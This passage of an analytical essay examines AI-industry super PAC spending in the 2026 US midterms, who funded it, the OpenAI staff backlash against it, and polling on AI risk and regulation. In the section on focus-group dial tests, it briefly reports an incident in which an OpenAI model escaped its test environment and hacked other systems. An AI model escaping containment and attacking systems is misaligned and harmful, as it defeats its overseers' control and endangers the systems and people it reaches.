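The punishment is partly a message to politicians in other races. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". Other members of Congress could infer that they risked the same, without Fairshake having to spend anything against them.

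Leading the Future has a similar structure. The main committee collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By the end of June 2026 it had sent each about $20 million. It has also funded the nonprofit Build American AI and a state committee in Florida, and it later added Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres.

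Josh Vlasto, who runs the network with Zac Moffatt, told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". The news outlet NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Vlasto denied opposing state laws and pointed out that the network supported New York's. The phrase "national regulatory framework" does not specify how strict the rules would be, so candidates who wanted tough rules and candidates who wanted almost none could both use it.

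### Who paid for it?

Nearly all the money traceable to a donor came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their firm, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The table uses federal filings as reported by NOTUS and by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| Donor | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | $12.5 million in 2025 and the rest in 2026 |
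| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | $12.5 million in 2025 and the rest in 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | In 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | In 2025 |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 | To Think Big, in 2025 |
| Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir | $250,000 | To American Mission, through Lonsdale Enterprises, in 2025 |
| Perplexity, an AI company | Not reported | The network named it as a main donor in 2025 |

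Some reports attribute part or all of Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million to their firm, but it is the same money. The main committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, of which Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $50 million, so Perplexity cannot have given it much that year. Perplexity may have given more to an affiliated nonprofit, which would not have to name its donors.

News reports give totals for the network that range from about $50 million to $140 million, because they count different things:

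- **More than $100 million** was the funding that the founders announced at the launch.
- **$125 million** was the network's own total for 2025, including its nonprofits.
- **$50.8 million** was what the super PACs reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).
- **More than $75 million** was the total in June 2026 in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), from a tally of federal filings. It matches the 2025 filings plus $25 million that Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave early in 2026.
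- **More than $140 million** was the network's own total in April 2026, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported.

Pledges that had not yet been paid probably explain much of the gap between $125 million and $50.8 million. The network had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but only half of that had arrived. If the $125 million also included the $25 million that came from Andreessen's side a few months later, about $24 million would be left for the nonprofits. That is close to the difference between the $70 million in cash the network said it had at the start of 2026 and the roughly $50 million its super PACs reported. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess because the network has not published a breakdown.

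### The Delaware companies

Federal law also requires political committees to report whom they pay. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding this information. According to its summary, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), each super PAC had paid almost all its money to a single new company.

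Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants over $6.4 million, 96.8% of its spending. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group over $4.1 million, 94.4% of its spending. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying political advertisements in bulk, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both were registered in Delaware and gave mail centres as their addresses.

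By late October, the sums had grown to $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. The total of $38.7 million is more than most estimates of what the network spent on elections. Those estimates usually count only spending for or against particular candidates, and the payments to the two companies also covered consulting.

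The complaint is about who received the money. The Campaign Legal Center suspects that established advertising firms did the work and did not want the public to know. Some may have feared publicity or losing clients, since firms that work for one party are pressured not to help the other. That would be embarrassing, but it would not conceal a donor. Leading the Future has said its practices are legal. Nobody has ruled on the complaint, and in October the FEC did not have enough commissioners to act on it.

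### Public First and Anthropic's money

Leading the Future's main rival is Public First, which started a few months later to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson is one of its leaders. Like Leading the Future, it has one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and one for both (Public First PAC). Voters could not tell from the first two names that these groups focus on AI.

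Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026, citing the misuse of AI models and the danger that powerful systems might escape their users' control. In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election.

This restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $20 million reserved for public education can spend that money on education and its other donations on elections. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First PAC without this restriction.

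Anthropic is Public First Action's largest known donor, but most of the group's money seems to have come from elsewhere. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given a quarter of it. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies had also donated. The public can therefore trace more of the money in Leading the Future's main committee than in Public First Action, a nonprofit that argues for transparency about AI.

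Public First's donors also have their own interests. Anthropic sells AI models, and rules that match its existing practices would cost it little. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that he thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some safeguards, especially for children. Carson accepts that a federal law could override state laws if it dealt with the problems comprehensively. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican whom Public First supported, said she wanted clear, uniform national rules, which is close to Leading the Future's slogan.

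### Advertisements that left out AI

American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for Congress in Texas. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that it did not mention AI explicitly and came closest when it referred to technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". An advertisement for another Texan, Jessica Steinmann, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support law enforcement and make life more affordable.

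Most advertisements by AI super PACs did not mention AI, according to the Tribune, which gave no exact count. It said polls showed that most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres near them. Groups with an unpopular cause have long campaigned on other subjects, and Public First's committees similarly used generic names to obscure their cause.

The tactic can help a candidate win, but it can't persuade voters that AI is safe. A voter who liked Gober's support for Trump learned nothing about AI from the advertisement. Gober's victory therefore doesn't show that voters in his district wanted lighter AI rules, although he may well vote for such rules. Leading the Future used its election money mostly to try to choose legislators, while Build American AI made the public case for the technology.

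The spending may have worked in a few primaries. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting Gober, who was running for an open seat, so voters had no incumbent to default to. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described three Republican races from the first big primary night, in March. The network's candidates won all three, with more than $500,000 behind each of them. Two weeks later, AI and cryptocurrency groups did much worse in Illinois, where Fortune (2026) wrote that they "spent big and lost often".

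Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the groups mostly supported people who already agreed with them. That makes it hard to say how much the money changed policy. If Gober would have won without the network's advertisements, it gained only his gratitude. Even if they decided the race, it gained one vote from a new member of Congress, who would usually have little say over which bills move forward.

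### Why attack Alex Bores?

Leading the Future's most expensive attack was on Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. He was running in the Democratic primary to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The seat is so safely Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after persuading legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law. It still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC.

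That can be consistent, since a group can accept a compromise and still want to defeat the person who asked for more. Opposing that person also shows other legislators that they may face the same treatment if they write a tough bill, even if they later settle for a mild one.

By 19 February the network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him. In the end, Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

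Rogelberg puts AI safety groups' spending on Bores at $19 million because she includes groups outside the Public First network. Sledge puts the combined spending of Leading the Future and Public First at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the figures above. By any of these counts, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

Bores still lost on 23 June, finishing a close second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had given $10 million to support Lasher, who was already the favourite. The $8.1 million may have lost Bores some votes, but nobody can show that it decided the race.

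Lasher's win was a strange result for an industry that wanted light regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

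Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Bores thought the attack had drawn attention to the cause. He said the race showed that "a minor or latent issue in politics is actually at the forefront", according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

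Both men want AI regulation, so they have reason to tell the story this way. The $15 million or more that AI safety groups spent on Bores would have made almost any state assemblyman better known. But the groups might have spent less if Leading the Future had not attacked him, so the attack may still have helped him.

This is a weakness in the Fairshake model. A threat to spend $8 million against a politician is much less frightening if the attack is likely to bring her $15 million in support and national publicity. The threat could still work on a legislator who doubts that Public First will help her, or who would rather avoid the trouble. Bills that legislators decide not to write leave little evidence, so the deterrent effect is the hardest part of the network's record to measure.

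Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, clearly was not deterred. He refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He made AI super PACs an issue in his campaign for the state senate and won in the same week that Bores lost.

Public First had little success either. Kovacevich said it had wanted to show that it could elect a prominent champion of AI regulation, and had failed.

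### The revolt at OpenAI

Brockman said that he had donated in a personal capacity, but many people still associated the super PAC with OpenAI, where he was president. Hashim and Irwin of the newsletter Transformer, which is critical of the network, write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped to found the super PAC.

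Some OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In a May interview, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June the company's chief strategy officer showed staff a preview of a blog post on political activity. The published version said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

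Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had told The New York Times in February that the couple's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. The money never came, and the public learned why only when the newspaper obtained Brockman's message, Stan (2026) reported on 1 October in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

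In July, some of the staff also pledged over $200,000 of their own money jointly to Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that wants stricter AI rules. Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. His own message partly supports this, since he cited the effect on colleagues as a reason for regret. But he did not say he now favoured stricter regulation, and he may simply have decided that the donation was not worth the trouble.

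Other support weakened too. A representative of Conway said in October that Conway regretted giving money to the network, and its main committee reported no new donations for the third quarter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Altman had good reason to distance his company from the spending, which had upset his staff. But if he thought it was about to succeed, he would have had a stronger reason to stay quiet. His remark was about AI money in general, so it applied to Public First as well as to the network his colleague had funded.

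### What happened in November?

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November general election, mostly in safe seats, far less than the roughly $24 million it had spent on primaries by the end of June. Together, these come to about $34 million, roughly a quarter of the $125 million it had planned to spend on the elections.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered by 26 October was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million there supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million, which includes spending on Graham's primary runoff. By either figure, this was the most the AI industry spent on a competitive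 general election race.

The network could not save Graham in a bad year for her party, even by concentrating its money on one state. Her defeat does not prove that the money was useless, since she might have lost by more without it, and many Republicans with no AI money also lost that night.

Another of its early successes also did not last. One of the three winners in March was a Republican in a North Carolina district that Axios called a red seat. She appears to have been Laurie Buckhout, whose primary campaign received $509,000 from the network. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, beat her in November.

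White's headline figure of $250 million covers both cryptocurrency and AI money, and most of it is cryptocurrency money. AI groups on all sides spent $79 million in races for 68 House and Senate seats, of which Leading the Future spent less than half. White also found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and that $74.7 million had gone to losing campaigns. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money that Fairshake and its allies spent in a single race, failing to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

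Brown's victory also matters to the AI groups because his defeat two years earlier had been the most persuasive example of the strategy they copied. If members of Congress now think they can survive the most expensive attack an industry has ever paid for, they have less reason to fear a smaller one.

Other AI groups had mixed results in November. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million in total supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost to a Democrat whom supporters of AI safety had also backed in the Democratic primary.

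### Why a high win rate proves little

Leading the Future describes its record much more favorably. After the March primaries it said it was "proud to back three successful candidates". In July its spokesman said its money would help it continue "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The results so far seemed to support him. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by early July, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost.

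That is a success rate of 96% in decided races. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won. Both networks could do this well because they mostly fought in different races and often backed candidates who were likely to win anyway.

Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning without its help. On average, 19 of them would win even if its advertisements had no effect. Finding out whether its money matters would require knowing how those candidates would have done without it.

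White shows how much easy races can inflate a group's success rate. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A spokesman combined both sets into a success rate of about 92%. The result in competitive races is more useful, but a group that wins half its close races may have achieved a lot if it mostly backed underdogs, or nothing if it backed slight favourites.

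Leading the Future can reasonably reply that the primary is often the only contest that matters in a safe seat, and that $500,000 can make a difference in an open primary with several little-known candidates. Fox News reported that the network was putting $1.5 million into Republican primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa on this logic. But President Trump had already endorsed its chosen candidate in two of those races, so a victory there would be little evidence of the power of AI money. One of those two candidates, Aaron Flint, went on to a general election in Montana that was still too close to call the next morning, although Fox had described the district as reliably Republican.

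A group can also support a safe incumbent to gain a friend in Congress rather than to change the result. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that politicians notice who spends money on them and may be afraid to anger an industry that will probably spend more next time. But some of this money went to politicians who disagreed with the network's donors. In the autumn the network spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who was co-sponsoring a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. It may have hoped to win him over, or just wanted to back another winner.

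The network finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank. Hashim and Irwin expect it to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028, which would mean giving up the Fairshake model's reliance on allies in both parties.

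## Did these campaigns change what the public and officials believe?

Election results are a poor guide to what people think about AI. If a dismissal campaign had set off a cascade, more people would be saying that fears about AI are overblown, and fewer would be voicing those fears. The beliefs of the public and of officials need to be checked separately, because an official can start talking differently about AI without changing her mind, and a new government can change the official position without persuading anyone.

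### Concern rose early and has not fallen

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026.

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over |
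|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Andreessen published his manifesto. Over the next three years of essays, lobbying and advertising, the overall figure stayed within two points of its 2023 level. The campaigns may have prevented a further rise, a possibility the trend alone can't rule out. But there is no sign of the fall that a successful dismissal cascade would produce.

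Gallup asks a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. So opinion moved the campaigners' way for a while, but almost all of that gain disappeared within a year.

Concern began rising again sooner among young adults. The "more harm" share among people under 30 fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They make up about a fifth of adults, so the share among everyone older must have fallen by roughly 13 points between 2023 and 2025. Pew also found concern falling among people over 50 and rising among people under 30 over those two years. This makes it harder to credit effective accelerationism with the decline, because the movement spread through memes and podcasts that probably reached few retirees.

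Perhaps older people tried chatbots and found them useful. In a summer 2026 survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people who already like AI use it more, so the gap doesn't prove that using it makes people less worried. In Gallup's 2026 survey, familiarity with AI kept rising while attitudes toward it got worse.

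### Few people think there is too much regulation

Pollsters have worded their questions about AI regulation too differently for their results to form a single series going back to 2022. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same question in two 2026 surveys of about 1,300 adults each, and most respondents took both. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in June and July 68% did. The change is too small to distinguish from chance. Only 8% said "too much" each time. Another 22% said "about right" in the summer, and some of them may share the campaigners' view that the country doesn't need new rules. Even among Republicans, 58% said "too little".

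Other polls give similar results. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), written for Fox News in May, reported that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative, because it is easy to favour safety when the question doesn't mention any downside. A Gallup survey published in September 2025 and summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

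The campaigners usually warn that regulation would mean losing to China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), the polling company Change Research put that trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority still chose stricter regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, also included counterarguments in its June poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, so most of them were not asking for AI to stop.

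The message about a race has had more success than the message that AI is safe, at least with Republicans. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. President Trump has talked repeatedly about AI dominance, and Republicans may be following him rather than the investors. The research organisation RAND also concluded in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* that public opinion broadly matched the White House's talk of a race. But the Gallup research from 2025 found that Americans wanted rules for AI as well as for their country to win.

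Americans also seem to accept part of Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. In a July 2026 survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said that when the industry drafts regulations, it designs them mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said mainly to protect the public. But 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system, so most did not conclude that the government should leave AI alone.

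### What did the votes on data centres measure?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. They voted for restrictions or against new projects in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several towns there banned data centres outright, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. The 41 results are also not a representative sample of the country, because towns tend to hold such votes where people are already angry.

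These votes show that the industry has failed to make its buildings welcome, but they don't necessarily reject everything the accelerationists stand for, because most opponents give reasons that would apply equally to a large factory. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, more than the 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Gallup reports that half of the data centres' opponents cited the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth cited the local quality of life, and a similar share cited costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

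Voters also had local grievances. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said that rural Texans had noticed the same politicians closing schools and giving billions to data centres. The state's tax exemption costs close to $3.3 billion, by one estimate. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to a fight over pollution that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years.

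The two Annenberg surveys are a better test of whether fear of AI drives opposition to data centres than people's stated reasons. Between late winter and summer, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. If fear of AI had been driving the opposition, the two should have risen together. Using AI also makes little difference to how people feel about data centres. In the summer survey, 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed one in their area, though the two groups were 25 points apart on how they expected AI to affect the country.

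Many opponents of local data centres would also change their minds for money. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults and asked those who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% would require more than $1 million. Someone who expected AI to kill her children would presumably not accept $10,000, unless she thought one more data centre wouldn't affect the risk.

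So the votes are weak evidence of whether people think AI is dangerous in the sense that Andreessen disputes. They may still matter more to politicians than any survey about AI risk, because votes decide elections. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win key races.

### Do messages about AI change minds?

Researchers can measure the effect of a campaign through experiments in which they randomly choose who sees a message. Surveys taken years apart can't separate that effect from everything else that happened in between.

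Several researchers have tested the campaigners' own words, but without that design. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them five anonymous quotations about AI. One was Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report that 32% of voters agreed with this claim and 31% disagreed, the lowest agreement for any of the five. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment", which Andreessen had mocked a few weeks earlier. Sam Altman's more modest statement about AI speeding up science had 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.

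These results show how popular the statements were, not whether reading them persuaded anyone, and an unpopular argument can still win over a few people. Andreessen's quotation also combined several claims, so someone who thinks AI is harmless but finds the phrase "moral obligation" pompous might have disagreed with it.

In July and August 2026, the consulting firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which people in a focus group record their reactions while they hear a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported that a "techno-optimistic" script was poorly received. Listeners doubted the promised miracles in health and food production, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a phrase from Andreessen's 2023 essay. However, the project aimed to find good arguments for safety rules, so whoever wrote the script had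 little reason to make it as persuasive as possible.

The same groups showed how much a concrete example matters. In the first round, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most people in the groups had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious thought the story made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had taken them for fearmongering. This fits the availability heuristic and suggests that a risk is harder to dismiss once there are incidents to describe. But focus groups are small, and other parts of the script changed too.

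*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closer to testing whether optimism reduces support for regulation. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing, and measured their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. The positive text raised optimism about AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points, but it reduced support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 4 points, from an average of 42 among people who read nothing. That reduction missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069, against a cutoff of 0.05), although the paper's abstract reports it without that caution. The negative text raised support by about 5 points, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.027).

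The negative text also made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about 11 points, while the positive text had no clear effect on that question. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the positive text was about energy-efficient buildings and the negative one was about AI as a whole. Participants also answered just after reading a single message, whereas a campaign repeats its message for years. Still, if a 21-point gain in optimism barely affects support for regulation, optimistic advertising may not do much for a candidate who wants fewer rules.

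### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People often dismiss existential risk by saying that talk of it distracts the public from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

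The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

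So the distraction argument seems to be wrong about individual readers. It could still be right about institutions, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because governments have limited budgets and regulators have limited staff. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about dismissal campaigns, because their positive headlines described what AI could do and did not call the people who worry about it "doomers".

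Participants in all the groups thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms. There are simpler explanations for this than a dismissal campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

Longer exposure to arguments about AI risk may have larger effects. After a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk at a public Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. But people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and the study had no comparison group.

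### What campaign research suggests about the advertising

The super PACs mostly advertised candidates, a kind of persuasion that political scientists have long studied. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero.

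They found two exceptions. Contacting people long before an election persuaded some of them when the effect was measured immediately, but the effect then faded. Campaigns also persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. The second exception favors the opponents of an industry that wants light regulation, because the polls suggest their position is more popular.

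Kalla and Broockman's average applies to general elections, where most voters already have a party to guide them. It doesn't cover primaries, on which Leading the Future spent most of its election money. Given their result, the network's autumn advertisements are unlikely to have changed many votes. But the result measures votes rather than beliefs, so it can't show whether years of posts and podcasts changed how people think about AI.

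The evidence suggests that the campaigns did not persuade the public at large to dismiss AI risk. Concern is as high as it was in 2023, most people want more regulation, and the best-known optimistic claims are not very popular. The campaigns might still have slowed a rise in concern, or persuaded particular groups such as startup founders, whom national polls barely capture.

### Officials changed their language in 2025

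In 2023 senior politicians talked openly about AI as a threat to humanity. According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how societies assess such risks, the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

Parts of the press were already dismissive. *Nature* published an editorial that June urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the fear sounded more like religion than research. But *Nature*'s editors wanted action against AI's current harms, so they can't be counted as repeating Andreessen's argument. Their scepticism may still have helped him by making extinction slightly embarrassing to discuss.

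The official tone had changed by February 2025, when governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Vice President J. D. Vance told them he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, and to ask whether it or the public would benefit. This advice is close to Andreessen's argument about bootleggers and is the clearest trace of the campaigners' reasoning in a major official speech.

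Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the British institute kept working on some of the most serious risks, and the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title, recommended testing advanced models for national security risks. Policy therefore changed less than the declining use of the word "safety" in official documents would suggest.

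### Who or what changed it?

The most obvious cause of the shift in official statements is the change of US administration, which is enough to explain it without a cascade. Trump took office three weeks before Vance's speech and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day.

Investors did help choose who spoke for that government. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. David Sacks became Trump's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined the White House as a senior policy adviser on AI. If their appointments changed the official line, they did so by putting people who already held these views in office, not through a cascade. This may be a more reliable kind of influence than persuasion.

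Fear of China was another cause, and it was well established before 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, senior members of the Biden administration came to believe that AI as capable as people might arrive suddenly and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. They responded by restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Some of these ideas came from people who took the dangers of AI very seriously, so it is possible to believe in a race without thinking AI is harmless. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. By December, according to Fortune (2025), Trump was promising "total dominance in technology".

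A change of government explains the British case less well, because the Labour government that renamed the institute had been in office since the previous July. It may have wanted to please Washington, which would resemble a reputational cascade between governments. But ministers also had a plausible reason of their own to drop the word "safety", which had come to mean everything from offensive chatbots to human extinction.

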